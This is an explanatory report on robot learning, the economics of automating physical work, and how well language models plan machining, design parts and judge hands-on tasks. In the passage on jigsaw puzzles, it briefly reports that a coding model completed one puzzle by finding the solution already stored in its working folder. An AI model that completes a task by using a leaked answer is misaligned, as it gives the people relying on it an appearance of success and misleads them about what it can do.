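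Yu and colleagues used this design to test whether a bigger language model makes a better robot. They replaced the usual small vision-language model with a 552-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, left that model unchanged, and trained only the parts that handle movement. In a set of simulated tasks, this system did slightly better after 10 demonstrations per task than a two-billion-parameter version after 50 (87.8 against 85.6 per cent). With a real robot, it plugged in a charger nine times out of ten, compared with four out of ten for the smaller version, mostly because it lined up the plug better. Ten attempts is a small sample, and success fell to 45 per cent when the researchers changed the objects or surroundings in simulation, though the smaller versions fell further. The most telling figure is probably the median time per run of movements, which was 216 milliseconds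 on four high-end chips. The system avoids most of the delay by using the big model's internal state instead of having it write text. General language models and VLAs are therefore beginning to merge.

### Demonstration, then practice

A VLA learns in stages, starting with broad pretraining. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, plus images and text from the web. For the later π0.7, Ai and colleagues also used failed and clumsy attempts, and video of people using their hands. A model trained on both good and bad examples would normally perform somewhere in between, so they labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from one to five, and whether the robot made a mistake. When they use the model, they ask it for quality five and no mistakes.

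Developers next tune the model on one task by demonstration. An operator steers the robot through the task many times, and the model is adjusted until it reproduces the movements. A model that only copies can at best match the demonstrator. Small errors also move the robot into positions that no demonstration covered, where the model makes larger errors.

The last stage is trial and error, a form of reinforcement learning. The robot attempts the task on its own, sometimes with an operator who takes over when it goes wrong, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Amin and colleagues then train a second network to estimate, at any moment, how many steps remain until success. Call that estimate $S$. A stretch of $N$ steps was better than expected by

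$$G = S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}} - N$$

If the robot seems to be 400 steps from finishing folding a shirt, and 50 steps later seems to be 320 steps away, then $G = 400 - 320 - 50 = 30$, so that stretch saved 30 steps. If it drops the shirt and seems to be 450 steps away after those 50 steps, then $G = 400 - 450 - 50 = -100$. The developers label stretches with $G$ above a threshold "Advantage: positive" and the rest "Advantage: negative". They count the operator's corrections as positive and retrain the policy on all the data. When the robot is working, the policy gets the positive label with every instruction, so it favours the movements that went well.

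Practice at folding T-shirts and shorts took two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots, with no corrections by operators, after which the robots finished 50 per cent more items an hour. Assembling cardboard boxes was harder and took two rounds, each with 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. Output first fell and then doubled. With a limit of ten minutes per attempt, the box practice took at most 320 hours of robot time, about eight working weeks for an apprentice. This answers part of Karvonen's case, since people's verdicts supplied the score that physical work was supposed to lack, and the practice took a manageable amount of time. But these are the company's own results, and people had to judge each attempt and reset the scene. A bad attempt at a box spoiled some cardboard, but a mistake while practising on a lathe or a live cable could be dangerous.

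### The 100,000-year gap

The strongest objection to this view is that robots have too little training data. In a *Science Robotics* editorial, *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. That looks about right, since someone reading 250 words a minute without sleep would read some 130 million words a year, or about 13 trillion in 100,000 years, which is the scale on which developers train language models. Robots need video paired with the commands that moved the robot. The largest such dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of it, which multiple robots and operators had collected in less than a year. Goldberg reasoned that at one year of data per year, a general-purpose robot is 100,000 years away.

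Goldberg expects general-purpose robots to come eventually and did not mean this as a forecast. The calculation assumes that collection stays at its 2025 rate and that a robot needs as much movement data as a language model needs text, and both assumptions are unlikely to hold. If the total doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years in about seventeen years. VLAs start from a vision-language model and keep much of what it learned from text and images, and the result with 10 and 50 demonstrations suggests that a better starting point reduces the need for robot data. Still, robot data is scarce. The largest dataset listed in *CogACT2* (2026), a VLA that learned from pooled robot recordings, has 2,376 hours, or about fourteen weeks.

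Drones and walking robots already practise in simulation, which Karvonen also suggested, but Goldberg considers it unreliable for handling objects. Whether a gripper holds a glass depends on the points of contact, tiny deformations and friction that varies with the surface texture, and an error of less than a millimetre can make it drop the glass. A newer idea is to learn the simulator from recordings, as *DreamDojo* (2026) does with 44,000 hours of video of people using their hands. This avoids having to write down the laws of friction, but video shows only friction's visible effects, so the learned simulator may also get friction wrong.

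Researchers have made the most progress with video of people. Goldberg had doubted that it would help much, because software can't recover precise finger movements from ordinary internet clips. Since then, companies have recorded people at work with cameras on their heads and devices on their hands. *EgoScale* (2026) trained on more than 20,000 hours of these recordings and found that each doubling of the data cut the error in predicting hand movements by about the same amount. Lower error went with better performance on real robots. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) kept the robot data and the amount of training fixed and increased the human recordings from none to 7,831 hours in four equal steps. Success on four real tasks rose at every step. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) cites a study in which human recordings did better than the same number of hours from robots. *EgoStudy* (2026) warns that differences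 in how people and robots move can limit what carries over, even when the hand tracking is accurate.

Generalist's *GEN-1*, released in April 2026, was pretrained on half a million hours of data that people recorded with wearable devices. It used robot data only in the last stage of training, which took about one hour per task. The company reports an average success rate of 99 per cent on simple jobs such as packing phones, compared with 19 per cent for an earlier model without the pretraining, but does not claim 99 per cent for every task it tried. Dyna Robotics trained its DYNA-2 model on over a million hours of first-person video and aims for ten million. A million hours is 114 years of continuous recording, which shrinks the gap between text and human recordings from 100,000 to one to roughly 900 to one.

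A log-linear law is less encouraging than it sounds, because each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much data. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, in the newsletter topicqueue, gives DYNA-2's overall scores on 14 tasks as 20, 28, 45 and 53 per cent after a thousand, ten thousand, a hundred thousand and a million hours. At that rate, about eleven points for each tenfold increase, ten million hours would bring a score in the low sixties, and 90 per cent would take billions of hours. The newsletter is a weak source, and other improvements would surely arrive in the meantime. Scores on single tasks can also jump. The score for turning a key in a lockbox stayed at zero up to 100,000 hours and reached 90 per cent at a million.

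Goldberg's remedy is to put robots to work and record what they do. Waymo does this with its taxis. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million parcels, at about seven seconds each. To make robots reliable enough for customers before the data exists, both companies combine learning with conventional engineering, such as calculating an arm's path geometrically, and people step in when a machine gets stuck. The drawback is that data collected this way covers a narrow range of tasks. Ambi's robots learned mainly about parcels, and the next skill the company added was stacking them. No one knows whether adding similar skills one after another would eventually produce a robot that can do plumbing.

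### Forecasts and who makes them

The boldest forecasts come from people who sell robots or the parts that go into them. In August 2026, Tom's Guide reported that the chief executive of Neura Robotics, a robot maker, expected AI and robots to take over every physical task within two to five years, with "no exceptions" (*Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*). The Robot Report names Elon Musk of Tesla, which is developing a humanoid, and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, which sells chips to robot developers, among those who believe that humanoids will perform surgery, replace factory workers or serve as butlers "within a few short years". The sceptics have commercial interests too. Goldberg recommends the approach Ambi was built on, and Brooks, who puts profitable humanoids more than ten years away, sells wheeled robots that compete with them. Isola, who works at a university, gives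 no date and only suspects that the remaining limits can be overcome.

If "take every physical task" means that robots will do the work, the number of robots needed is enough to make five years implausible. Well over a billion people work with their hands, while manufacturers delivered humanoids in the thousands in 2025. Even if robot factories already matched the world's car industry, which makes about ninety million vehicles a year, building a billion robots would take eleven years, or nearly four if each robot worked three shifts and replaced three people. Isola's route would shorten this wherever a suitable machine is already in place, since a factory arm or a crane with an internet connection needs only new software. It would do little to automate work such as plumbing, where no such machine is in place.

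Neura's forecast is harder to rule out if it is only about ability. Folding shirts once took long training on a single robot and has since been done on an unfamiliar one, and a general language model can now operate a robot arm that wasn't designed for it. But the forecast covers "every physical task", which includes work done by feel in cramped places, where remote operators do badly and hardly anyone is collecting data.

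## The view that cost and setting matter more than ability

Brooks doubts that robots will soon have skilled hands, while Neura's chief executive expects them to do everything within five years. Other researchers think ability is no longer the main obstacle to automating much physical work. They argue that robots can already drive, pack, weld and carry if somebody arranges the surroundings to suit the machine, and that employers still hire people because people cost less.

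The fullest case for this view is Legate-Yang and Massenkoff's *What work can robots do?* (Anthropic, 2026). They estimate that robots can perform about three quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs but are cheaper than people at only 0.3 per cent of all tasks.

### Rating tasks by setting

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff define a robot as an autonomous physical machine that senses and acts. An automatic car wash counts, but a surgical system that a doctor steers throughout does not, according to InternetUA's *Роботи вже здатні виконувати три чверті фізичної роботи у США* (2026). The definition therefore excludes the remote-controlled machines that feature heavily in the case for rapid automation.

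They had Claude sort the O*NET tasks by the most demanding setting in which today's robots could cope.

| Claude's rating of the task | What the setting is like | Example of such a setting |
|---|---|---|
| Not physical | | |
| Physical, but beyond today's robots | | |
| Possible in a purpose-built setting | Designed around the robot | Factory assembly line |
| Possible in an orderly setting | Tidy and predictable, with people working there too | Warehouse |
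| Possible in an unstructured setting | Changing in ways nobody planned | City street |

The same O*NET task can be easy for a robot in one workplace and impossible in another, because the setting can make part of the task unnecessary. On a car assembly line the body stops at the same spot every time, facing the same way, so a welding arm can repeat one movement all day. In a repair shop every car comes in with different damage, so the arm would first have to find where to weld.

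The robot ratings grade surroundings with the labels E0 to E3, but studies of language models use the same labels to grade how much time a model saves. In the 2023 study by OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, E0 marks a task on which a language model saves little or no time, as the website Singulariki explains. The other labels there depend on whether a model could double the speed of the task, and with what extra software. An E2 in one study is therefore not comparable with an E2 in the other.

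### How much work robots could do

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff estimate that physical tasks take up 46 per cent of US working time, after weighting tasks by how long they take and how many people are employed. Choi (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능*, a Korean news report on the study, reports that robots can do the tasks that make up 74 per cent of that physical time in at least one of the three settings. That comes to 34 per cent of all working hours (0.46 × 0.74), most of it in limited settings.

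Robots could do most of the work of taxi drivers and warehouse packers, among others. But today's robots can do little of the work of nurses and general repair workers, even in highly controlled surroundings. The obstacle in those jobs is ability, and cheaper robots would not help. Physical work that no robot can do in any setting takes up about 12 per cent of American working hours, which is a substantial exception to the argument about cost.

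Robots, language models or both could affect about 80 per cent of working time, according to Anthropic. The remaining 20 per cent is either highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that robots lack. Physical tasks that robots can't do make up at most 12 of those 20 percentage points, so at least 8 must be desk work or conversation. The 80 per cent combines tasks that a language model could speed up with tasks that a robot could do, so it is a poor measure of how much work machines could do without human help.

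Robots and language models affect different workers. Workers whose jobs robots could do are more often men, with less education and lower pay. In an earlier paper on language models and the labour market, Anthropic found nearly the reverse. People in the jobs where Claude does the most work earned 47 per cent more than people in jobs where it does almost none, and were 16 percentage points more likely to be women.

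McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us* estimated that software agents could in theory handle 44 per cent of US working hours and robots only 13 per cent, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). The software figure is close to Anthropic's, whose totals imply that language models, but not robots, could affect about 46 per cent of hours. For robots, Anthropic's estimate is more than two and a half times McKinsey's. Purpose-built settings probably explain part of this gap, because counting every task a robot could do somewhere designed for robots gives a far larger total than counting only the tasks it could do where people do them now.

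### An index built from abilities

In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) avoided rating individual tasks. They wanted to know where robots might matter if current research succeeds, and a measure based on demonstrations can't show that.

They used Google's Gemini to condense 78 documents on robotics into 16 capabilities, such as moving over ground, handling soft objects and sensing force. O*NET describes every occupation by 52 human abilities, among them finger dexterity and oral expression, and rates how important each one is and at what level the job needs it. A small language model from OpenAI then rated how closely each capability relates to each ability, from 0 to 4. It did so twenty times for every pair, with prompts that cast it as a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer or a safety inspector. An occupation's raw score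 is

$$S_o = \frac{\sum_a R_a\, w_{oa}}{\sum_a w_{oa}}$$

where $R_a$ adds up the ratings of ability $a$ over all 16 capabilities, after dividing each by four, and $w_{oa}$ combines the importance and level of that ability in occupation $o$. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that $R$ is 8 for finger dexterity and 2 for oral expression. A job with a weight of 0.6 on dexterity and 0.2 on speech scores 6.5, and a job with the weights swapped scores 3.5.

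Pile-driver operators ranked first in exposure among 774 occupations, and sewing-machine operators second. Truck drivers, tree trimmers and airline pilots were in the top twenty. University teachers held most of the lowest ranks. Telemarketers, whom Frey and Osborne had ranked as almost certain to be automated in 2013, were also near the bottom. Exposure was higher where pay and education were lower, as in Anthropic's study, and leaving out any one capability hardly changed the ranking.

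Hand sewers also rank near the top, although soft cloth is hard for robots to handle. The index scores them highly because sewing uses abilities that roboticists are trying to reproduce, whether or not they have succeeded. Sartor and colleagues call their measure an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work, and warn that it leaves out present technical limits, cost and regulation. The published scores are relative to the average occupation, so they can rank jobs, but this upper bound can't be converted into a share of hours to compare with Anthropic's 34 per cent.

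### When a machine pays

None of these numbers tells an employer whether to buy a robot. For that, Legate-Yang and Massenkoff estimated what it would cost in a year to have machines do the amount of work that one person does. They counted purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision, as Nakamura (2026), in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, explains in a Japanese article on the study. In a simplified form that leaves out interest, the machine pays if

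$$\frac{P + I}{T} + M + E + H < s\,W$$

$P$ is the machine's purchase price, $I$ is its installation cost, and $T$ is its life in years. $M$, $E$ and $H$ are the yearly costs of maintenance, electricity and human supervision. $W$ is the yearly cost of employing a person, and $s$ is the share of that person's job that the machine takes over.

Suppose a robot costs 60,000 dollars, takes another 40,000 to install and lasts eight years, so the equipment comes to 12,500 dollars a year. Maintenance adds 5,000, electricity 500 and the part of a supervisor's time that it takes up 12,000, for a total of 30,000 dollars a year. The worker it would replace costs 36,000 a year. If the robot does 97 per cent of the job, it replaces labour worth 34,920 dollars and the employer saves 4,920 a year. If it does half the job, it replaces 18,000 dollars' worth and the employer loses 12,000 a year. The robot has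 to do about 83 per cent of the job to break even.

(A robot that does half a job can still pay if the employer has two such workers and can hand over half of each job, or runs a second shift. Then it replaces 36,000 dollars' worth of labour. A workshop with one worker doesn't have that choice, and a real workplace has to reorganise before it can use the hours that the robot frees.)

The same arithmetic explains the study's contrast between packing and welding. Choi reports that robots can do 97 per cent of the work in packing jobs, one of the occupations where they are competitive on cost. Robots weld very well, but a welder also moves large parts into place, climbs ladders and inspects the finished joint. Each of those tasks needs more machinery, and automating the whole job would cost about five times as much as employing the welder. A machinist's job is probably closer to the welder's,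 because many of its tasks on the O*NET list involve setting up, measuring and fixing things around the cut.

Cost had already proved a severe limit on automation by software that only has to look at things. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg and colleagues asked which visual tasks American firms would find worth automating. In their example, a small bakery has five bakers who each earn 48,000 dollars a year and spend about 6 per cent of their time checking whether ingredients have gone off. A camera system could take over the checking but would save only about 14,000 dollars a year, far less than it would cost to develop and maintain. Across the whole economy, only 23 per cent of the wages paid for visual tasks were worth automating at the costs of the time. Sartor and colleagues cite the study to show why exposure to AI should not be mistaken for adoption.

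Much of that obstacle has since gone. The bakery would have had to pay somebody to train a system on pictures of its own ingredients, but it can now photograph them with a phone and ask a general language model that reads images. Such a model may not be accurate enough for flour, but the bakery no longer has to bear the development cost alone. Something similar could happen with robot software, as Isola expects, but not in the same way with the arm, which somebody has to build and install for each customer.

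If cost decides the matter, robots should spread where labour is expensive, and evidence from outside the study supports this. Fortune (2026) describes research on China between 2008 and 2012, in which a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage made firms more likely to adopt robots, especially productive and privately owned firms. After Germany introduced a minimum wage in 2015, the plants most likely to respond with robots were those with many people doing simple, routine manual work. Differences between countries are also consistent with this view. Garg and colleagues found that physical machinery is the main route to automation for roughly 5 per cent of exposed tasks in low-income countries and 25 per cent in high-income ones. This comparison is weaker evidence about wages than the two studies of wage rises, because rich countries also have more capital and better infrastructure.

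### The fifty-year record

The study also found that since 1977, jobs more exposed to robots have had larger falls in wages and employment than other jobs, and that each year robots have become able to do about 2 per cent of the physical work they previously couldn't.

Robots could have hurt those jobs for half a century even though they are cheaper than people at only 0.3 per cent of tasks, because the O*NET list no longer includes work that machines have already taken over, like hand spinning. If firms buy robots fairly soon after they become cheaper, the share of remaining tasks at which robots are cheaper will be small in any year, even when robots are taking over a lot of work. The 0.3 per cent is better read as the current backlog than as a measure of how much robots have changed, or will change, employment.

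The wage record also needs caution because factory workers were exposed to import competition as well as robots, so a worse record for their jobs doesn't by itself show the effect of robots. Anthropic's earlier paper acknowledges that studies of industrial robots reach opposing conclusions about employment. One reason is that gains and losses fall on different people. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that firms that adopt robots become more productive and hire more people overall, possibly at the expense of competitors and the production workers the robots replace. The chance of moving into a better-paid occupation has also fallen sharply since 2000, and the paper attributes part of the decline to industrial robots.

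If the slow rate of 2 per cent continued, robots would need about 34 years to become able to do half of the physical work they cannot do now. Most of the progress behind that rate came before the general-purpose robot software of the past few years, and nobody yet knows whether the rate has changed.

### Claude as the judge

Claude assessed the tasks, the time people spend on them, what robots can do and what it would cost. Nakamura notes that some ratings of robots' ability were based on examples of similar work because there were no direct examples. The results are therefore estimates based on other estimates, and a consistent bias, such as too much trust in makers' demonstrations, would affect all of them.

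Asking a second language model would not settle this, since models trained on much the same text can share the same mistakes. Comparisons with people and with actual robot use are better checks. Sartor and colleagues checked their model's ratings against a survey of people. Garg and colleagues found that countries where their model rated manufacturing as more open to physical automation had more industrial robots per worker. *Collaborative Robots in the Workplace* starts from the judgements of human experts, rather than a language model, to build an index of jobs suited to robots that work next to people. It also ranks repetitive physical jobs highest, but it finds more potential in hospitality and farming than earlier measures for other kinds of robot did. These checks suggest that AI ratings get the broad order of jobs right, but they give much less support for the levels. Even careful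 estimates of the level can differ widely, as McKinsey's 13 per cent and Anthropic's 34 per cent do.

The cost figure is even more sensitive. Choi reports that a further 20 per cent fall in robot prices would raise the competitive share from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent of working hours. So if Claude's price estimates were a quarter too high, robots would already be competitive for more than twice the share of working hours that the study found, though still less than 1 per cent. The share would reach a tenth of all work only if the estimates were more than three times the true prices. That seems unlikely for equipment that firms have bought for decades, but less unlikely for new kinds of robot that hardly anyone has installed.

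### Will prices keep falling by three per cent a year?

The forecast that robots will take 40 years to become competitive at 10 per cent of tasks assumes that their prices will keep falling by about 3 per cent a year, as they have in the past. At that rate, a robot will cost about 30 per cent of its current price after 40 years. The forecast therefore implies that robots have to become about 70 per cent cheaper, and the date depends only on how fast their prices fall.

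| Yearly fall in robot prices | Years until prices are 70 per cent lower |
|---|---|
| 3 per cent (past trend) | 40 |
| 5 per cent | 24 |
| 10 per cent | 12 |
| 20 per cent | 5 to 6 |

Wages also matter, but the study's calculations hold them and the content of jobs fixed. If wages rose by 1 per cent a year while robot prices fell by 3 per cent, robots would reach the same position relative to workers after about 30 years.

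There is some reason to stick with the slow trend. General-purpose robots have been about ten years away for a long time. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, recall a Wall Street analyst who said so in 1983, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. But they collected these forecasts to make the point that people who have heard too many of them may miss the real progress of the past year. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff themselves ran a scenario with faster progress, and they cite business surveys which suggest that robot use in the US could nearly double within three years. (Doubling from a low base is compatible with a small share of all work.)

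The larger problem with extrapolating the price of robots is that the price is only part of the cost. According to Sartor and colleagues, installation, integration and the skill needed to program and maintain the system have been major barriers compared with the cost of the hardware, and better AI promises to reduce all of these. It may also reduce supervision. In the made-up example above, a robot that is 20 per cent cheaper to buy saves the employer 1,500 dollars a year. Software that halves the cost of installation and supervision saves 8,500, and lowers the share of the job that the robot has to do from 83 to about 60 per cent.

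Some of the costs of using robots come from limits in their ability. A supervisor costs money because the robot can't be left alone, and a purpose-built setting costs money because the robot can't cope with an ordinary one. Better control software would cut both costs, but cheaper motors would not. The price trend of the past fifty years doesn't show how fast software can cut them. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff also list preferences and regulation as barriers, but these are different, because a customer who wants a human nurse will still want one when the software improves.

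Cheaper supervision doesn't make every machine profitable, either. If installation and supervision cost half as much as before, the robot in the example costs 21,500 dollars a year, and the employer still loses 3,500 if the robot does only half of the job. To avoid that loss, someone has to teach it the rest of the work or find a second job for it in the same building.

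## Can language models plan hands-on work?

Researchers can test what a language model knows about manual work without giving it a robot. They ask it how to make a part or mend a machine, and a person who knows the trade checks the answer. Clumsy grippers or costly installation can't cause a bad plan, so these tests come close to isolating physical judgement, the ability to predict how materials, tools and bodies will behave.

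### Karvonen's brass part

Karvonen published one such test in April 2025. He asked models for a detailed plan to make a small brass part on two computer-controlled machines: a lathe, which spins the metal against a cutter, and a mill, which moves a spinning cutter over stationary metal. The part is a rod 3/16 of an inch (about 4.8 mm) thick and more than ten times as long. It has two flat faces and some threaded holes near one end, and a hole drilled crosswise near the other. He wrote that most machinists in a small workshop would treat it as routine.

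He tried Claude 3.5 and 3.7, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Anthropic and OpenAI models never gave a reasonable description of the part, although many of them matched some human experts on a standard test of visual reasoning. They missed the flats and the holes, or added holes along its length that weren't there. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better and identified most of the main features on about one attempt in four. Even then it missed the rounded corners of the flats, which a machinist needs to know about to pick the right cutter.

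Gemini sometimes read the part correctly, so Karvonen could judge its planning separately from its vision, and the planning was bad too. It usually suggested holding the rod in a collet block, a steel block that grips one end of a bar, and clamping the block in the mill's vice. The mill would cut the flats and threaded holes at the free end. Then the operator would turn the block by 90 degrees and drill the crosswise hole. Anyone picturing the setup would see that this can't work, because the crosswise hole belongs at the end inside the block, where steel still surrounds it after the turn. The operator would have to take the rod out and grip it somewhere else.

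The other big error takes some arithmetic to appreciate. A rod that a lathe grips at one end behaves like a diving board. If the cutter pushes sideways on the free end with force $F$, the end moves by

$$\delta = \frac{F L^3}{3 E I}, \qquad I = \frac{\pi d^4}{64}$$

where $L$ is the length sticking out, $d$ is the thickness and $E$ is the stiffness of the metal (roughly 100,000 newtons per square millimetre for brass). Take a rod 4.8 mm thick and 48 mm long, and a push of 20 newtons, about the weight of two bags of sugar. The end moves nearly 0.3 mm. The cutter then removes too little metal there, and the rod comes out as much as half a millimetre too thick at that end, in a trade that often works to hundredths. It may also start to vibrate against the cutter, which machinists call chatter and which ruins the surface. With a rod only three times as long as it is thick, the same push moves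 the end by less than a hundredth of a millimetre. Machinists therefore take special care once the ratio passes about three to one. The prompt gave the dimensions, so Gemini had what it needed to see that this ratio was over ten, but its plans consistently ignored the problem.

The formula also explains why the mentors start with a much thicker bar. Karvonen's example was a bar four times as thick, which is 256 times as stiff. Even if the single deep cut pushes ten times as hard, the metal behind it moves only about a hundredth of a millimetre. Gemini did not propose this. When asked directly about chatter, it suggested the textbook remedy of supporting the far end, which can make thin brass bow.

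The plans also had smaller mistakes. Some called for a standard starter drill that would probably have hit a thicker section of the part before its tip reached the right spot, and some let the finished part drop freely, which could damage its delicate threads. Karvonen thought the answers read like those of "someone who can parrot textbook knowledge".

The test covered one part, and one machinist judged the plans without a score sheet. But he published the models' plans next to his own, so other machinists can check his verdict, and the clamping error is objective. The main limitation is that all the models tested are now well over a year old.

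### Marking a plan like an exam

Andy, a mechanical engineer and co-founder of Amodo, describes a more systematic test in *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*. The post is undated, but the models included Claude Opus 4.6, which places it in 2026. Models received engineering drawings of two parts and a list of available metal bars, and had to write a sequence of lathe operations in a fixed format. A program then ran about 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks on each plan, such as whether rough cuts came before finishing cuts and whether each diameter was within tolerance.

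A plan that scores 95 per cent usually leads to a scrapped part. After cutting the end of a bar flat, for example, the operator has to reset the display that shows the cutter's position, and if the plan leaves that out, every later length is wrong. Andy found that some errors were harmless, such as choosing a chuck that takes longer to set up, but that plans scoring 95 per cent usually contained at least one error that ruined them. If a plan had 40 checks and a model passed each one 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, fewer than half of its plans would be entirely right. To get nine plans in ten right, it would have to pass each check about 99.7 per cent of the time. In practice the errors come in clusters, because one mistake, such as leaving out a support, can make several later checks fail. A model that learned to include the support every time could therefore improve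 suddenly.

The models mostly put the operations in a sensible order, and they aimed for the middle of the permitted range on finishing cuts. One of the bars on offer was a trap, large enough to contain the part but with only 5 mm left for holding it and cutting it off, and every model avoided it every time. The models often made mistakes on things they had done correctly elsewhere. They left out the support, didn't reset the display, or mixed up two diameters on the same drawing. Most of them also usually failed to cut a couple of millimetres past the end of the part to leave room for cutting it off cleanly.

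None of the models produced a fully working plan for the harder part, so the "sometimes" in the title presumably refers to the easier one. On the harder part they often failed to return anything the program could mark, and Claude Opus 4.6 was particularly prone to getting lost in long reasoning. Andy then let the models review their own plans with no guidance, a sentence of guidance, or twenty lines of hints about common mistakes, but the scores didn't improve.

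Compared with Karvonen's results, the problem seems to have changed from not knowing what to do to not doing it reliably. The comparison is rough because Andy's models chose from a list of bars and planned for one machine, while Karvonen's had to invent the whole process for two machines.

### Late-2026 models and machining programs

By the autumn of 2026, researchers could test much stronger models. *MillBill* (2026), a November paper from researchers in Russia, tested models on 100 parts from a public design library, 90 of which need cutting from more than one side. The models got an exact digital description of each part, so they didn't have to interpret a picture. They could write and run their own code, and had to return finished cutting programs. A simulator then ran each program and measured how much of the part's surface lay within 0.1 mm of the design.

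| What wrote the cutting programs | Surface within 0.1 mm (%) | Surface cut too deep (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model | 7.9 | 39.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3 | 1.5 |
| Conventional planning software, no language model | 97.0 | 0.8 |
| The same software with Qwen3.8-27B adjusting the plan | 97.4 | 0.5 |

GPT-6 Astra's score is impressive next to the results of 2025, when most models couldn't describe a simple rod. The score is an average over surface area, so it doesn't mean that 94 out of 100 parts came out right, and a cut that goes too deep can't be repaired. The two general models went wrong mainly when converting coordinates for a part lying on its side and when allowing for the tool's dimensions. Each had a budget of two dollars a part and no feedback from the simulator, so they could probably have done better with more help.

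In the bottom rows of the table, the planning software reached 97.0 per cent without a language model, and adding Qwen raised that by less than half a point. The software applies standard shop practice, such as roughing before finishing and choosing the largest cutter that fits. A language model added little where people had already turned such knowledge into rules and geometry.

The simulator does not model clamping, bending, vibration or wear. A plan could have scored 100 per cent even if it called for gripping the rod over the hole still to be drilled and cutting the thin section without support. So the test shows that the best models have become good at the geometry of cutting, but it can't detect either of the mistakes Karvonen thought most telling. Testing GPT-6 Astra on his brass part would check for those mistakes better than another hundred simulated parts would.

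Training data for machining is growing, but it has much the same gap. In September, *CNCGEN* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced about 50,000 synthetic machining jobs, each linking a part to its operations, its tool paths and the metal left after every step, and kept 800 records of real jobs for testing. It verified the synthetic jobs by comparing shapes, so a model trained on them will presumably learn little about how a thin rod behaves under pressure. Andy suspects that a much better collection is on "dusty, oily hard drives" in machine shops, where the drawings and inspection reports are stored alongside the programs that made the parts. The inspection reports would at least record which plans had failed.

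### Parts that have to fit together

Design comes before machining and needs some of the same judgement, since parts have to fit and move. *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Zou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra in October on computer-aided design (CAD), the making of exact three-dimensional models of parts. The model recognised all 12 parts it was shown. It also built 12 designs from written descriptions, all of which met the listed requirements.

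Some of those designs still wouldn't have worked because they had gaps where pieces should have joined, or drive components that couldn't transmit motion because nothing held them in place. Nobody had listed "the drive must be attached to something" as a requirement, because an engineer would take it for granted. When the model worked from drawings of several parts that belonged together, one set fitted, one set overlapped, and one couldn't be assembled at all. In another case, making a housing deeper filled in its holes. There were too few cases for the failure rates to mean much, but the kind of failure is informative, since the parts looked right but were wrong in how they related to each other.

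GPT-6 Astra could check and revise its work, which helped in some of the complex cases. But the error often rose and fell from one revision to the next, and fixing one fault could introduce another. This was a little better than the useless self-review in Andy's test, but still too unreliable to use without supervision.

### Seeing the job

A model that advises on hands-on work also has to see what is in front of the worker. *RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models in October on 1,378 computer-generated photographs of rooftop solar installation and car repair. The models were excellent at reading labels and number plates, but worst at reading a tape measure. On average they got within an eighth of an inch 11 per cent of the time, and the best two, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did so 36 per cent of the time. Models also judged three quarters of upright tape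 measures to be leaning. When asked whether a bolt that fixes the solar panels to the roof was present, they scored 67 per cent on average, and the best scored 82 per cent.

Models that read well did not tend to be better at judging small parts and positions, so a model's skill with documents is a poor guide to its usefulness on a roof. On the three questions where Perrault and colleagues could make the comparison, the models ranked in broadly the same order on real photographs. However, the best models were about as good as a single human rater at deciding whether a photograph adequately proved that a job had been done, a question on which people also disagree.

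In *Frontier models are surprisingly bad at jigsaw puzzles*, the screenwriter John August (2026) describes spending several days in July trying to get Codex 5.5, Claude Fable and Claude Opus 4.8 to match puzzle pieces from photographs. The models wrote sensible plans, then proposed matches that couldn't fit. Codex solved a 36-piece digital puzzle at the first attempt. It also finished another, but by its own account it had found the solution in the same folder. This was one person's hobby project with changing instructions, and the models struggled mostly with tracing outlines and finding corners. It is therefore weak evidence about vision and hardly any evidence about physical judgement.

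Models can also give repair steps in the wrong order. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (June 2026) tested six models on 991 Reddit questions about phones, computers and lost data. GPT-5.4 did best, but all six made serious mistakes, and for data recovery they often suggested risky steps before the owner had secured the data. Yet models can do well on written questions about faults. In *DiagnosticIQ* (May 2026), a test on industrial maintenance, people who said they had worked with the equipment got only about 42 to 44 per cent right, and leading models correctly answered many of the questions those people missed. The paper's explanation is that the models may be matching vocabulary more than diagnosing. The people's low scores also suggest that written questions are a poor measure of what a maintenance worker knows.

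### Can a person supply the hands?

A model with good judgement might not need a robot, because it could tell a person what to do. The best evidence on this comes from a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. They worked alone on a series of hands-on tasks for eight weeks, without an instructor. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

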